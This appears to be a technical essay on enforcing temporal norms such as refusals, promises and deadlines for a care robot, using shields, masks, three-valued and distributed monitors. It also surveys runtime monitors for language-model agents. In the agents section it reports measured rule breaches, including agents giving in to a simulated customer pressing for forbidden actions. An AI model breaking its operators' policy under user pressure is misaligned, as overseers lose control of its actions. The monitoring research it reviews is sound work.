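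Building a shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A mask adds only its stored truth values to the agent's state, so the number of states grows at most exponentially. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that restricts the agent in the same way, if the mask has access to the same information.

Someone still has to find the formulas for that mask. For example, the water in a 100-litre hot-water tank must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A designer can give these requirements to a shield as they stand. For the mask, the designer must first work out when it is safe to switch the valve. An open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres a second, so the mask permits opening it only at 93 litres or less, which keeps the tank at or below 99 litres after three seconds.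 With the valve closed, the tank can lose 1 litre a second, so the mask permits closing it only at 4 litres or more, which leaves at least 1 litre. The designer does this lookahead by hand and would have to repeat it for a stronger pump.

A shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom know how the environment will react. Their method estimates the probabilities from samples and then plans for the worst case consistent with them. The shield guarantees, with high confidence, that the agent satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. In their experiments, the agents' rewards recovered as the number of samples grew. This method would suit a rule whose outcome depends on how a resident tends to respond, but the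 refusal norm does not require a model of those responses.

### A mask for the refusal, but not for the promise

The refusal norm becomes a mask on the action "ask":

¬((¬invite) S refuse)

The mask omits the Y from the original norm because the robot evaluates the mask before it asks. On the ten-step trace, the formula is true after steps 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7. The robot could therefore make both its requests, at steps 2 and 7, but could not have asked at steps 4 to 6 or 9, and cannot ask at step 10. Since the robot can always stay silent, this mask permits exactly what the canonical guard permits.

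No mask of this kind can make the robot keep a promise, because a mask on "deliver" only determines when the robot may deliver. The canonical guard for F deliver also excludes moves that would make delivery impossible, such as giving away the last tea bag, but it always allows the robot to wait.

The robot therefore also needs a mechanism that starts actions. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a layer on top of an agent's own decision procedure that blocks forbidden actions and inserts required ones the agent would not have chosen. It handles only duties that concern the present or next step, so it cannot handle "deliver eventually".

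EnfGuard, the enforcement tool by Hublet and colleagues, can handle duties with deadlines. It distinguishes events it can suppress, events it can cause and events it can only observe. It keeps a list of unfulfilled duties, and if a deadline arrives before the duty is fulfilled, it causes the required event. In their example, every event A must be followed by a matching B within 30 time units. When A occurs at time 0 and no matching B has followed by time 30, the tool causes B at that moment.

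This works for deleting a recording, which a program can do instantly, but bringing tea takes longer. If the robot waited until the deadline to go to the kitchen, it would be too late, so it has to account for how long the errand will take.

### A deadline and a forecast

Suppose again that the robot must deliver within five steps of promising, so its second promise falls due at step 14. With the interval counted in steps, the norm is:

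G ¬((¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S[5,5] promise)

The deadline makes this a safety norm, so the robot can look ahead for a breach. Suppose the errand takes three steps: going to the kitchen, fetching the tea and handing it over. The robot may make a move if it will still have enough steps before the deadline to finish the errand.

| If the robot has only waited up to | Steps left | Steps the errand needs | Can it still deliver in time? |
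|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Step 11 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Step 12 | 2 | 3 | No |

The robot may wait at steps 10 and 11, but at step 12 the only permitted move is to go to the kitchen. This guard leaves the robot free until the last step at which it can still keep its promise, rather than requiring it to deliver at once.

In a real home, the corridor may be blocked or the kettle slow, so the robot can only forecast the number of steps. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* proposes combining such forecasts with the robot's history. Like the promise norm, its rules pair a condition on the past with a requirement for the future. The robot's planner supplies several predicted sequences of events. One monitor checks the condition against what has happened. If the condition is true, another monitor checks the requirement against each prediction. The robot then chooses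 among the predictions that pass.

The condition for the promise norm is that a promise is open, and the requirement is that F deliver holds on a prediction ending at the deadline. Suppose that after step 11 the planner offers three plans: stay with the resident, go straight to the kitchen, or recharge for two steps first. Only the second plan delivers by the deadline, step 14, so the monitor discards the other two. If no promise were open, all three would pass.

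The same software can evaluate both parts, because reading a prediction backwards turns F deliver into O deliver. The underlying monitoring library takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation, but the robot may have to check thousands of predictions before each decision.

The requirement should not be F(deliver ∨ release), the form of the original promise norm, because the robot could then choose a plan in which it does nothing and the resident is predicted to release it from the promise. The guards of Alechina and colleagues have the same weakness if a robot uses them unchanged, because they permit a move if at least one continuation complies, even if that continuation depends on the resident's cooperation. This is reasonable in their setting, where the guard regulates every agent's moves. But a robot controls only its own moves, so the game underlying a shield is a better model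 for it.

The predictions described in the paper last up to 30 seconds and contain hundreds of states, which may also be too short for some promises. If the robot has promised tea within the hour, almost every 30-second prediction ends without tea, so the monitor would discard almost all of them. The planner would have to predict the errand in much coarser steps, or the rule would have to apply only when little time is left. The paper does not test the method on a robot. Filtering cannot correct a forecast that is too optimistic, so a designer should add a margin to the estimated length of the errand.

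### When no permitted move is left

Enforcing promises and refusals together creates a new problem. Suppose the robot promises at step 1 to remind the resident about an exercise class by step 5. At step 3 the resident says, "No more reminders, please." The robot has not given the reminder by step 5.

| Move at step 5 | Permitted by the refusal? | Permitted by the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reminder | No | Yes |
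| Wait | Yes | No |
| Do something else | Yes | No |

The two norms together permit no move. Varricchione and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one action is always available. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, show when that assumption is safe. If all the norms are prohibitions on actions and the robot can always wait, the norms never conflict. Duties to act are also safe if the robot can carry out each one whenever it applies and no two apply at once. The reminder is a mixed case, in which one norm requires what another forbids.

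Their example is a robot in a care facility. The family wants it to leave the room immediately when they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device immediately when asked. If both happen at once and the robot stops, it fails both of them. In the reminder example, a robot that stops at step 5 breaks its promise but respects the refusal. Doing nothing therefore settles that conflict in favour of the refusal, even if the designer never considered the question.

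More lookahead would not help much. The resident's refusal at step 3 created the conflict, and the robot could have avoided the conflict only by giving the reminder at step 2 or by not promising at all. A shield that had to be safe against everything the resident might say would forbid the promise at step 1, along with any other promise to do something that a person might later decline.

A designer can at least search for such dead ends before the robot is in use. Alechina and colleagues show that this search takes at most doubly exponential time when guards can contain arbitrary temporal formulas, and polynomial time when they contain no temporal operators. Guards can do without these operators if, for example, the model already has flags for open promises and standing refusals and a count of the steps left.

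#### Deciding which norm wins

One remedy is for the designer to rank the norms, either with weights, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, or with a general policy. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) aims to select a set of compatible norms that keeps the most important and relevant ones, using a policy that the designer can change.

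*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) derives the ranking from what a person has said and when. A prohibition prevails wherever it overlaps with a permission or obligation, unless the person stated the permission or obligation later and it is no broader than the prohibition. If the resident first says "remind me about the class" and then "no more reminders", the robot must stay silent. If the order is reversed, the class becomes an exception and the robot may give the reminder.

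Olson and colleagues tested these rules in a dialogue program that shares people's preferences with others. The program answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. In one, Plato says not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says the program may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the program declines to answer, because the later permission covers a narrower topic (juice) but a broader audience (anyone). The result shows that the program applies the rules correctly. It is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because the researchers wrote both the dialogues and the correct answers.

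The rules also handle only one person's wishes at a time, and an obligation only makes an action permissible. The program would therefore be permitted to remind the resident, but no rule would make it do so.

#### Ending the promise

A ranking determines which norm the robot breaks, but the promise remains open and the robot still fails to keep it. If the robot made the promise to the resident, it is more natural to treat the resident's refusal as a release. In research on commitments between agents, Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists releasing and cancelling as separate operations. The difference matters because, in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a release terminates a commitment, whereas cancelling one can violate it. The robot must not be able to cancel its own promise and record this as a release.

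The designer can include the refusal among the events that end the promise:

(¬remind ∧ ¬release ∧ ¬refuseReminders) S promiseReminder

This formula becomes false at step 3, so at step 5 the robot may wait without breaking any norm. The two remedies differ if the resident says at step 4 that reminders are welcome after all. With a ranking, the promise is still open and the refusal no longer stands, so the robot gives the reminder at step 5. With a release, the robot has no obligation to give the reminder, although it may offer it again.

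Treating a refusal as a release would be wrong if the robot had made the promise to someone other than the person refusing. If it promised a daughter to remind her father about the class, the father can refuse the reminder but cannot release the robot from its promise to her.

#### Telling the person

The robot can also ask what the resident meant. If it waits until step 5 and says "I promised to remind you about your exercise class", it has already given the reminder. At step 4, directly after the refusal, it can ask "Does that include the one I promised you for today?", which doesn't mention the class and comes while the resident is already talking about reminders. If the resident says yes, the robot is explicitly released from its promise, while a no counts as a later, narrower exception to the refusal. If the resident doesn't answer, treating the refusal as a release seems the better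 default for an exercise class, but not for a medicine that would be dangerous to miss. For such a medicine, the designer should agree in advance with the resident and the care staff on what the robot will do.

In the daughter's case, the robot should follow the father's refusal and tell the daughter that it cannot keep its promise. It should do so as soon as he refuses, while she still has time to call him herself.

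## When the robot's record is incomplete or wrong

A mask on "ask" prevents a repeated request only if the refusal is in the robot's record. So far, the ten-step trace has represented both what happened and what the robot recorded. In a real home, the record comes from microphones, sensors and software, and it can differ from what happened.

### One missed refusal

Suppose the robot fails to record one event but records all the others correctly, and the events themselves stay the same. The table shows the effect on "stands", the bit for (¬invite) S refuse.

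| Record | "stands" is 1 at steps | Effect on the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3–5, 8, 9 | Correct |
| Refusal at step 3 missing | 8, 9 | Wrongly permits asking at steps 4 to 6 |
| Invitation at step 6 missing | 3–9 | Wrongly forbids asking at steps 7 and 8 |
| Refusal at step 8 missing | 3–5 | Wrongly permits asking from step 9 on |

The bit recovers from an error once the robot correctly records the next refusal or invitation, because a refusal sets it to 1 and an invitation sets it to 0, whatever its previous value. Some flags don't recover this way. If the robot misses one visit, the flag "odd" for watering the plants on every second visit stays wrong until the robot miscounts another visit. If it records a refusal that never happened, O refuse stays true permanently.

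Failing to record a refusal is worse for the resident than failing to record an invitation, because the robot will probably correct its record only by asking again and hearing "no" again. A refusal should not lapse too early for the same reason. If the robot promises to bring tea but does not record the promise, the resident is left waiting, whereas if it records the promise but not the delivery, it brings a second cup.

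### How each failure shows

| Failure | What this robot's log contains | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|
| It mishears the refusal | A request, then a wrong or doubtful answer | The transcription has a low confidence score |
| The resident refuses by gesture | A request, then silence | No answer follows the request |
| The resident refused before the robot was switched on | Nothing | Only from someone else's records |
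| A restart clears the bits | A start-up entry | The robot raises a matter that was settled yesterday |
| The resident refused another robot | Nothing | The resident says "I already told the other one" |

Gestures are a particular problem for the camera norm. The camera is off when the robot asks to switch it on, so the robot cannot see the resident shake their head.

### A third value

A monitor that starts every bit at 0 treats "no record of a refusal" as "no refusal". It can avoid this by using a third value, "unknown", written "?". The usual rules for combining the values are:

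- "Not unknown" is unknown.
- "a and b" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.
- "a or b" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

The update rule for the refusal stays the same: stands := refuse ∨ (¬invite ∧ stands). If the robot cannot make out the answer at step 3, it sets "refuse" to "?", and the bit "stands" is unknown at steps 3 to 5. At step 6 the invitation makes ¬invite false, so the bit returns to 0. If a refusal already stands, an unclear answer leaves the bit at 1, because "? or true" is true.

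An unknown value concerns something that has already happened, and later steps may never reveal it. In contrast, Cranefield and Winikoff's undecided expectations depend on future events.

The designer still has to decide, for each norm, what the robot does when a value is unknown. The robot should ask about the camera only if "stands" is definitely false, and should film only if consent is definitely true. If it doesn't know whether a promise is open, it can ask the resident. If an answer is unclear, it can say at once that it didn't catch the reply. But asking a day later whether the resident has ever refused the camera would come close to repeating the request, so the robot should check with the care staff instead.

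Storing true, false or unknown takes two bits instead of one, and some information is still lost. Suppose the resident says "not that one" and the robot cannot tell whether this means the camera or the microphone. The monitor marks both refusals as unknown and no longer records that at least one is in effect. To keep that fact, it would have to store every combination of values that is still possible. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of values, so this is practical only for small groups of related norms.

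### Starting values and saved bits

A simpler remedy is to start "stands" at 1, as if the resident had refused before the trace began. The robot then never repeats a request that the resident refused earlier, but it also cannot make its acceptable first request at step 2 and has to wait for the invitation at step 6. Under the cautious rule, the robot stays silent for just as long if "stands" starts at "?", but it can look for the missing information, and it will not tell the resident that they refused when they may not have.

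After a restart, the robot can reload its bits if it saved them. It should therefore save the bit that records a refusal before it replies. If it says "All right, I won't ask again" and loses power before saving the bit, it asks again after the restart despite its promise.

Saved bits do not record what happened while the robot was off. A designer can treat a long outage as one step at which both "refuse" and "invite" are unknown, which makes "stands" unknown whatever its saved value. This would be excessive for a thirty-second reboot but makes more sense after a week in the repair shop, during which the resident may have told a nurse that they no longer want the camera.

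### A norm that the robot can check

In 2014, Alechina, Dastani and Logan proposed another remedy, which is to keep the imperfect monitor and replace the norm with the closest approximation that the monitor can check.

To see how this might work for the camera, suppose the robot reliably records its own requests and the resident's invitations, but often misses refusals. If the resident refuses only in answer to a request, the following norm is strict enough:

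G(ask → ¬Y((¬invite) S ask))

After each request, the robot must wait for an invitation before asking again, whatever the answer was. The robot complies on the ten-step trace, because the invitation at step 6 comes between its two requests. The formula does not mention refusals, so missing one makes no difference. However, the norm also forbids the robot from repeating a question that the resident did not hear. It also fails if the resident invites the robot to ask and then changes their mind before it does, because that refusal does not answer a request.

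### Several robots

On a ward, Ana might refuse the camera when the hall robot asks, and the room robot might ask her again three minutes later. This could happen even if the robots share a log, because messages take time to arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic for this situation. A machine can evaluate a formula about another machine, but only using events that could have reached it through a chain of messages.

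The logic adds an operator written @A(φ), which means that φ is true at the latest event of machine A that is visible in this way. The room robot could check this formula before asking:

¬@Hall((¬invite) S refuse)

The "since" is evaluated over the hall robot's own history. Each machine keeps a count of the events it knows of on every machine, along with the formulas' truth values at the latest known event on each. It attaches both to every message it sends. The receiver compares the counts and copies the sender's values for any machine the sender has newer information about, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer values. Bollig proved that the monitor's result always agrees with the formula's definition, and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

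The monitor adds modest overhead. In Bollig's main example, with four machines, it takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 machines to 17 kilobytes with 32. Unlike the bits of a single monitor, the event counts have no fixed upper limit.

The formula can still let the room robot ask too soon. If the room robot has never received any information from the hall robot, @Hall(…) is false, so its negation is true and the request is permitted. Adding @Hall(true) requires at least one visible event, but that event could be from last week. Similarly, in Bollig's example, a program merges a code change because it has received a message that the tests passed, while the message about a later failure is still in transit. For the camera, the room robot can query the hall robot and wait for the reply.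 It then has information about every refusal that the hall robot had recorded when it replied.

Invitations to a different robot are harder to handle. If Ana refuses the hall robot and later invites the room robot to ask, the formula about the hall robot's history remains true. The room robot can safely treat the refusal as lifted if it already knew of the refusal when she invited it. If neither robot had heard of the other's event, the messages do not show which came first. Synchronised clocks might settle the order. If they can't, the refusal should stand.

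### Can a language model remember the refusal?

A robot controlled by a language model could also use the model's context, the text of the conversation so far, as a memory. The model might be able to infer from this text whether a refusal still stands, but there is some theoretical reason to doubt that it can.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied an idealised transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It calculates with fixed-precision numbers, uses only earlier positions at each position in the text, and has no separate information about word positions. They proved that such networks can recognise exactly the properties expressible with "and", "or", "not" and one temporal operator, the strict version of "once". These are also exactly the properties whose smallest automaton never returns to a state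 it has left.

They also trained small transformers on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The best transformer always identified correctly whether a given symbol had occurred, which corresponds to O refuse. The transformers' best accuracy in identifying whether it was the last symbol was 64.8%. An older type of network, which updates a stored state at each step, reached 100% on both tasks.

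The paper does not discuss refusals, so applying its theorem to the camera norm is an inference. The smallest automaton for (¬invite) S refuse has two states, "stands" and "does not stand". A refusal moves it to "stands", an invitation moves it back to "does not stand", and another refusal returns it to "stands". Because the automaton can return to a state it has left, the idealised transformer cannot recognise a standing refusal on traces of every length. If refusals and invitations are the only events, the task is to tell whether the last event was a refusal, and the trained transformers did very badly on that task.

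Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, extend the theorem to networks in which some components can use only the few most recent positions. If these components can use only the previous position, the network gains the operator "yesterday", so it can recognise whether the last event was a refusal.

But a robot's trace also contains deliveries and steps where nothing happens. By the extended theorem, "once" and "yesterday" together cannot express any property whose smallest automaton has two states that can each reach the other and some sequence of events that leaves both unchanged. The refusal automaton fits this pattern, again by inference, because "refuse" and "invite" lead back and forth between two states and "deliver" changes neither. A refusal that can be lifted and renewed therefore needs "since". None of the networks in the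 2026 experiments generalised perfectly on the two test languages that "once" and "yesterday" cannot express.

These results do not show that a commercial language model will forget a refusal. They concern traces of unlimited length, while a day's conversation is finite. Real models also receive information about word positions, though two common ways of supplying it did not close the gap in the 2026 experiments. Most importantly, a model can write intermediate notes, which the theorems exclude. If it writes "camera refusal stands: yes" after every event, it needs only the previous note and the current event to write the next one. The note stores the same bit as the one-bit monitor, and an ordinary program can update that bit without the risk of error.

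### Agents with and without a monitor

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, measured how often language-model agents break such rules when handling customer requests for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). One rule in the agents' written policies required them to identify the customer before opening an order, which is a condition with "once". The researchers' system, Agent-C, checks every proposed action against the history and rejects it if it would break a rule.

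| Tasks | Model | Followed the policy, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Shop | GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Agent-C's design guarantees its perfect scores. The rates without Agent-C are more informative, but not every breach was a failure of memory. Some policy rules concerned the present action, such as which account may receive a refund. In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer pressed for something forbidden, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 23.5% of them. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better unaided. However, even a 7% failure rate would be far too high for a robot that makes several requests a day.

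*Soteria* (2026), a later system that combines planning with a monitor, also had no violations in five runs of an airline benchmark. It completed 50.8% of the tasks within the policy when it could retry its plan three times, and 60.0% in a run with eight retries. The monitor ensured that the agent kept the rules, but the agent still had to find a permitted way to do each task.

A monitor can replace the model's memory of past events, but it can't interpret what people say. Some of the policies required the customer's approval, which is only a sentence in the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agents a tool whose only function is to record that approval in the history. A robot would likewise need something to turn "I'd rather not" into the event "refuse". If a language model does this and gets it wrong, the monitor will enforce the norms using the wrong record.

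Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked existing recordings of agents against rules of the form "a risky action requires an earlier approval". The recordings in their main test contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, including those in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The program also mislabelled some unrelated tools as approvals, because it searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

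### A test routine

The designer needs to test each failure with at least one short trace whose right answer they already know. Every test below ends at a moment when the robot needs the camera.

| What the test covers | Trace | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | ask, refuse, invite | May ask |
| Misheard refusal | ask, mumbled answer | Says it didn't catch the answer, but does not repeat the request |
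| Gesture | ask, silent shake of the head | Does not ask |
| Earlier history | First start-up, with a refusal in the care home's records | Does not ask |
| Restart | ask, refuse, restart | Does not ask |
| Another robot | Ana refuses the hall robot, whose message is delayed | The room robot queries the hall robot and waits |
| Long conversation | refuse, invite, refuse, then 500 unrelated remarks | Does not ask |

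A robot that never asks about the camera would pass every test except the first. Each of the other tests therefore needs a second version that adds an invitation at the end, after which the robot may ask.

The designer can test the monitor on every short history. With three kinds of step (refuse, invite and anything else), there are 27 histories of length three. If the monitor starts with no refusal, a refusal is in force at the end of 13 histories and not in force at the end of the other 14. If it starts at "unknown", a refusal is in force at the end of 13 and not in force at the end of another 13, and the history with neither a refusal nor an invitation stays unknown. Bollig also used 27 histories to check programs that a language model had written with the new logic. In one run, the model first put the "since" outside the @ operator, which applied it to the wrong machine's history, and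 the model's own tests exposed the mistake.

A second monitoring program can provide an independent check if it can express the whole norm. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), one monitor found violations at six points in a set of medical evacuation traces, but a second program found only five of them. The sixth depended on elapsed time, which the second program's logic could not express. A refusal that lapses after 30 days would cause the same disagreement.

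Tests with typed events cover only the monitor. To test the first few failures, someone has to sit in front of the robot, mumble an answer, or shake their head while its camera is off.
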